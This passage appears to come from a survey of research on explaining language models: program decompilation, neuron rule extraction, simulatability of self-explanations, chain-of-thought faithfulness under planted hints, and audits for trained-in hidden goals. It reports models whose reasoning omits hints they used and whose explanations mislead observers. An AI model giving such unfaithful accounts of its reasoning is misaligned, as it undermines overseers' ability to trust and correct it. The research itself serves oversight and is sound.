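Absence rules, which identify words that suppress a feature, are the most useful discovery because people usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it, and those texts rarely contain the suppressing words. For example, one feature responds to web addresses, but less strongly if "twitter" appears earlier. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect in the first layer by adding suppressing words to texts, which made the features less active. How common such rules are is unclear, since the paper variously reports them for over a quarter, over a third and a majority of features.

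In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated entire networks into programs. They first rewrote each network, exactly or almost exactly, in a language whose commands correspond to the network's layers. They then removed every line that made little difference to the program's answers. For one network, which finds the most frequent character in a text, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The short program calculates each character's share of the text and picks the character with the largest.

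Huang and colleagues counted a translation as successful if the program gave the network's answer at every relevant position for at least 90% of inputs. Translation succeeded for all eight arithmetic-like and text-handling tasks on which a network could handle inputs longer than those it had trained on, and for 9 of 14 artificial languages. It failed for the networks that could not handle longer inputs. They suggest that those networks rely on tangled shortcuts that no short program describes. All the networks were tiny and each was trained on a single task. The researchers doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

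### Rules tied to single neurons

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) combines rules extracted from a model's behaviour with tests on its neurons, where a neuron is one of the numbers that an MLP layer outputs. The method, MechaRule, has four stages.

1. A language model compares questions that the model under study got right and wrong, and suggests possible conditions, such as "the result is between 175 and 200". RuleSHAP combines these into rules that predict success.
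2. A quick estimate of each neuron's influence narrows the search, in one case to about 43,000 neurons.
3. The researchers switch off groups of neurons by setting them to average values. If few answers change, they discard the group. Otherwise, they split it and test both parts, until they reach single neurons.
4. For each influential neuron, RuleSHAP finds a rule that predicts which answers change when that neuron is off.

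The third stage takes far fewer tests than checking each neuron separately. If one neuron among 1,024 is influential, testing the whole group and then both halves at each of ten levels takes 21 tests instead of 1,024. But this works only if the neuron's effect is visible when its whole group is turned off.

The main arithmetic test used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers below 300.

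| | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct (%) | 71.8 | 55.2 | 2.0 |
| Influential neurons found | 135 | 40 | 310 |
| Neurons whose rule reached an MCC of 0.70 on new questions | 114 | 12 | 115 |
| Correct answers that some neuron could spoil (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers that some neuron could fix (%) | 72.8 | 48.6 | 11.7 |

The last two rows count an answer if switching off any one of the neurons changes it, so they are less impressive than they look. In Qwen2-7B, each wrong answer had 135 chances to become right, and someone correcting it would first have to know which neuron to switch off. The rules could help identify that neuron, but their quality is uncertain. For Qwen2-7B, only 41 rules reached the same MCC when the researchers fitted and scored them on all the data, even though this should make a good fit easier.

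As a control, the researchers scrambled the labels before looking for rules in the first stage. This reduced the number of neurons with rules that worked well on new questions from 399 to 124 across the whole study, so the initial rules help to find neurons. But they are not essential, because grouping questions by how similar their activations were, without any rule, still found 342 such neurons.

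Where it was practical to test every shortlisted neuron separately, MechaRule found 66% of the influential ones with about 2% as many tests. It also found 97% of those that changed at least half of the answers in one of the groups tested. In arithmetic, it found about 77% of the neurons that turned right answers wrong when switched off, but only 12% of those that turned wrong answers right. Presumably, switching off a whole group of neurons does so much damage that it hides the effect of the one neuron whose removal would have helped.

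The method also worked on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where it found rules for 23 neurons in Qwen2-7B that held up on new examples. For this task, the method had to switch neurons off both while the model read the question and while it answered. In both tasks, a rule predicts when switching off a neuron changes the answer, but does not necessarily describe what the neuron computes.

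### How these methods compare with stated rules

As with a stated rule, a person can read a program for an attention head, run it on new text, and find a sentence where it fails. They can also edit the program, put it back into the network, and measure its effect on the model's answers. Editing GPT-4's sentence about last occurrences does not change how GPT-4 answers directly.

These methods don't need the model to describe itself, either. Claude wrote the programs for GPT-2's heads, and Hayes and colleagues checked them against GPT-2's activations.

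But these methods leave most of the network undescribed. The programs describe attention heads but not MLP layers, and MechaRule tests neurons but not attention heads. Someone who had read all 144 programs for GPT-2 still couldn't predict its next word. A rule that the model states covers a whole task in one sentence, but the sentence alone is not evidence about the network.

Tey and Jiang suggest using a program recovered from behaviour as a hypothesis about the network's internals, and a stated rule could be used the same way. If a model's stated rule is to keep each number that has already appeared, some attention head might link each number to its earlier copies. A researcher could look for a head whose program makes this link, replace its attention pattern with one that ignores the copies, and see whether the model still solves the puzzle.

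## Which explanations help an observer predict the model

Researchers score a surrogate by how often its outputs match the model's. Some explanations cannot be run as programs, such as a paragraph about why a model refused a request. Researchers can test these by checking whether reading one helps an observer predict what the model does when the input changes, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. The observer can be a person or another language model, and the explanation can come from the model itself or from a tool that reads its activations.

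*Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This policy would be bad because the model would refuse a student's question about the Second World War and might help someone who asked for "an explosive device". But if the model described the policy accurately, its explanation would be good, because a reader could use it to predict both mistakes.

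### Measuring the gain

An observer can often predict a model fairly well with no explanation, for instance by assuming that it will repeat its first answer. An early study of language models by Chen and colleagues reported only how accurate observers were with the explanation, which doesn't show how much the explanation helped. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had observers predict each answer with and without it, and used two measures:

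*gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without*

*normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without)*.

Suppose a model assesses 200 altered patient records. An observer predicts 150 of the assessments correctly (75%) without explanations and 165 (82.5%) with them. The gain is 7.5 percentage points, and the normalised gain is 0.075/0.25, or 30%. The explanations reduced the observer's errors by 30% overall, though they might have corrected 25 predictions and spoiled 10. A negative score means that the observer made more errors with the explanations than without them. The normalised gain becomes unstable when the observer makes very few errors without explanations. If the observer already had 198 of the 200 right, one more correct prediction would raise the normalised gain by 50 percentage points.

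The choice of altered inputs matters too. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because one weighs two grams and the other weighs one. To predict whether the model will say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer mainly needs to know what the model believes about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues avoided such large changes by pairing real records that differed in at most two features, such as two heart patients of different ages. They took 7,000 pairs from seven datasets on health, business, income and moral dilemmas, and used five language models as observers.

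All 18 models tested gave explanations that helped an observer predict their behaviour. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gain from 11.0% to 36.5%. The normalised gain was highest for diabetes (42.8% on average) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%). Larger models in the Qwen3 family gave more useful explanations, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

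When a model answers the same question differently from run to run, its inconsistency limits how much any explanation can help an observer predict it. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of 77.8%. The gain with the explanations was 35.6%, so inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall.

Explanations misled all five observers about 15% of the time with the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% of the time with the leading proprietary models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. In income predictions, though, misleading explanations were more common when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when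 their sex, race or age did. This suggests that the explanations misled observers because the models had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts, not because they were hiding a bias.

### Confidence and accuracy in people

Explanations may help people much less than they help language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. With GPT-4's explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5% that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

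The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question, but they could mislead people. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Language models acting as observers gained far more from self-explanations, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this gain may come from a greater willingness to guess, since these observers could apparently decline to predict an answer. On the questions that people also answered, the model observer made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. An explanation that helps one model predict another may therefore do little to help a person predict it.

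*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, compared several kinds of explanation on questions about short passages. GPT-5 mini was the observer, and the table gives its gain in exactly correct predictions for three small models.

| Explanation | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
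| Most influential sentence, inserted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word or words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent wording did not make the evidence more useful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar conflict when it asked models to edit an input to change their own decision. Prompting them to follow a rationale produced smaller edits that matched human reasons better but were less likely to change the decision.

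The large gain from chains of thought is also only partly specific to the model that wrote them. Llama's chains raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and about the other models by an average of 18.2 points. Much of what the observer learned must have been about the passage, such as whether it contained an answer.

### Planted hints

Many tests of self-explanations change the input only by planting a hint. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the researcher checks whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. If it doesn't, someone reading the chain of thought has no reason to expect the answer to change when the hint is removed.

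In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer always came first. The models picked up the pattern and almost never mentioned it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with planted hints. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* repeated the test on three small models and got a similar result. At least 80% of the chains that led to the hinted answer did not mention the hint. The paper objects that such chains may be merely incomplete, because a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer.

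One argument for it comes from sampling more chains. If *n* chains reach the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen chains mentions it is

*1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*,

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. With 16 chains, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B when the hint came from a professor. It hardly rose for the small models when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or in marks beside the answers.

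This is weak evidence that the typical chain is faithful. If 10 chains out of 100 mention the hint, one chain drawn from them has a 10% chance of mentioning it, but 16 chains have an 84% chance of including at least one that does, and a user normally reads one. The paper treats the difference between kinds of hint as evidence that the result isn't luck, but the same curves would appear if models mentioned professor hints occasionally and metadata hints almost never.

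A stronger argument comes from mixing prompts and chains. The researchers removed the hint from the prompt but kept the chain that the model had written when the hint was there. They then measured

*indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, chain written with hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint, chain written without hint)*.

With the professor hint, this was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains did not mention the professor. The chains must have carried some of the hint's influence, perhaps by presenting arguments for the hinted answer. However, the model that checked the chains for mentions of hints found only 31% of the real ones, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The paper's results on whether the chains mattered still held on a stricter set of chains that contained none of the hint's words.

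A chain of thought can therefore help cause an answer and still leave out what a reader needs to predict the model's next answer. In a test of simulatability, failing to mention the professor counts against the explanation, whatever the reason for the omission.

Hint tests also cover very little of what models do. Mayne and colleagues point out that the tests stop working once models learn to ignore hints. Success on them may not carry over to more general questions, since a training method by Hase and Potts gained 35 points on planted hints but only 2 on those questions.

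### Finding causes that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in models' answers to ordinary prompts. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps.

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that a separate model uses to detect the behaviour in each answer.
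3. **Investigate.** Claude thinks of possible causes and tests them with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support Claude's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

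```
function randomNum(max, min) {
    return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma got the range wrong, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. When Claude renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Other edits helped to narrow down the cause:

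| Edit | Answers with the wrong range (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87 |
| Rename both to `a` and `b` | 3 |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17 |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7 |
| Rename both to `upper` and `lower` | 57 |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73 |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93 |

Gemma seems to have relied on what the names suggest instead of following the arithmetic. The error occurred reliably only when both names were present, and other names that suggest limits caused it about half the time. The rest of the script made no real difference. Someone who knew this could predict what would happen with names such as `highest` and `lowest`.

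CHIVE also found chains of thought that gave the wrong reason for an answer when the prompt contained no planted hint. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show came first on the list, and when Claude moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

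Karvonen and colleagues used the measured results of the edits as the standard of truth, rather than Claude's explanations, which could still be partly wrong. Each test item was a claim that a certain edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers dropped edits with results in between, which could have depended on chance.

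### What activation readings added

The observer in this test, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other runs, it could also call one of the three tools from the earlier discussion of activations: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers repeated the test with two other observers.

The score, AUROC, is the chance that the observer gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

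| Observer | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any observer's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. The tools didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B either. More tool calls made no difference, nor did an overnight automatic search for better prompts and settings.

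The tools' outputs gave the observers little useful new information, so the observers were not simply ignoring them. The outputs often mentioned both the feature that an edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. For 479 true claims about Gemma, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only three cases. Vaguer clues were more common, but the observer could mostly find the same information in the conversation.

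In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user had not named a channel. It chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Using the conversation alone, the observer identified this source and leaned towards the correct prediction that changing the default would change Gemma's choice. The autoencoder's descriptions then mentioned famous streamers. Since xqc is one, the observer switched to the wrong prediction. Errors like this were common. With the autoencoder, Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

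Earlier audits by Marks, Cywiński, Sheshadri and their respective colleagues found that such tools help. In those audits, researchers had trained a model to have a hidden goal, habit or secret, and an auditor had to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools work there because the secret shows up in the activations but not in the prompt. If a model is hiding a word, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active even though nothing in the conversation mentions them. In the cases CHIVE finds, however, the cause is in the prompt, and the difficulty is working out which of many details matters.

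The test allowed observers to read activations but not to change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering (pushing activations in a chosen direction) because an observer who can intervene could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. This keeps the comparison fair, but the result doesn't show whether tracing a computation would have helped. The researchers suggest that the causal link may be visible only in the network's weights or circuits. It may also be present in the activations in a form that current tools don't reveal.

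Someone who can edit the prompt and run the model doesn't need these tools to answer such questions. The tools matter more for questions that no simple edit would settle, such as whether a model silently suspected that it was taking a test. The poor results here are a reason to be cautious about what the tools report on those questions, but they are not direct evidence of how the tools perform on them.

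The models' own explanations did not help with CHIVE's claims either. After training on explanations from CHIVE's investigations, the models wrote explanations that helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This conflicts with the positive results of Mayne and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks differ. A patient record has a few labelled features, so an explanation can mention the important ones, whereas a long conversation contains many details that might matter. The models were also often making mistakes they had not detected.

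### Do models have privileged access?

A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own workings that an outside observer of its behaviour cannot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the claim that models have such access as one of the field's core hypotheses. If they do, it could be worth asking them for explanations even when a stronger model is available to study them from outside.

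The usual test, from Binder and colleagues, compares a model's predictions about itself with those of another model that has the same information. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on three such tasks. One was to predict what Qwen3-8B would answer after its activations were patched, and another was to predict what it would answer after a hint was removed from the prompt. The table shows how often each model's predictions were completely correct.

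| Task | Qwen3-8B, trained (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, trained (%) | Qwen3-8B, untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a patch | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Qwen did better than Llama at predicting Qwen, but only after training. In the remaining task, models described which inputs activate a feature of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 and Qwen 70.3, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the advantage on this task therefore seems to come from having activations similar to those of the model being explained, which a different model can also have.

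The hint result is harder to explain this way, because both models saw only text. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model can succeed at such tests by self-simulation. Qwen could work out how it would answer the question without the hint and report that, while Llama would have to guess. Even so, Qwen would be answering a new question rather than observing how it reached its earlier answer.

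Mayne and colleagues used no training. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and compared how much each helped the observers. A model's own explanations had a higher normalised gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For Qwen3, the normalised gain was 34.2% with its own explanations and 31.2% with another model's, so the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. A model's own explanations might help slightly more just because they state its general opinions about heart disease, which it would also apply to the next patient.

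Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, using 23,944 examples each time. Each model judged claims about the other's behaviour as well as the other model did.

| Study | What the explainer had to do | Training on the task | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Describe features, and predict the effect of patches and of removing hints | Yes | Large for hints, smaller for patches and features |
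| Mayne and colleagues | Explain a choice between two options in words | No | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Judge whether varied edits change varied behaviours | Yes | None found |

Li and colleagues used nearly the same pair of models as Karvonen and colleagues, so the models are unlikely to explain the disagreement, but the range of behaviours may. A model needs to learn only one kind of effect for planted hints, whereas for CHIVE's claims it must first learn how the target model behaves in general. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that any private information might become useful only after more training. They also consider that the effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues did not find it for hints in another pair of models.

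Other recent results are also mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that models without special training generally estimated their own outputs better than other models did. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behaviour and predicted what they would do next. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records.

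*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) found an advantage for one pair of models but not consistently, and the explainer's general ability seemed to matter at least as much. Strong models also made simple mistakes about themselves. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a misleading statement to a maths problem would not change their answers, but GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten.

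The evidence so far suggests that privileged access, if it exists, is limited to certain tasks and often needs training. None of these comparisons involved a rule that a model had worked out from examples. They also can't show where a model's report comes from, which the search for parts of the model used for both choices and reports was meant to establish.

### Four methods side by side

Simulatability can compare very different explanations, but only by how useful they are for prediction. A stated rule could help an observer predict a model even if the model computes its answers in another way, and an accurate map of a circuit could be too complicated to help anyone. So each method also needs its own checks.

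| Method | What it explains | Access needed | How to check it | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | A set of examples, and any output that a program computes by running the rule | The model's text output | Run it on unseen examples, then compare its outputs with direct answers from a separate conversation | It solves the task, but the model answers in some other way |
| Probe | Whether an activation contains information about a chosen property | Activations and labelled prompts | Test it on new prompts and with control labels, then change the activation and watch the answer | It detects information that the model doesn't use |
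| Tracing | Which parts of the network affect an answer, and how they affect each other | Activations, and the ability to change them during a run | Suppress or swap the parts and see whether the answer changes as predicted | It misses backup parts, or covers only some of the computation on a few prompts |
| Surrogate | The behaviour of a model, or of one of its parts, on a range of inputs | Answers to queries for a whole model; activations or weights for a part | Measure agreement on new inputs, or put the surrogate in place of the part | High average agreement hides the cases where it is wrong |
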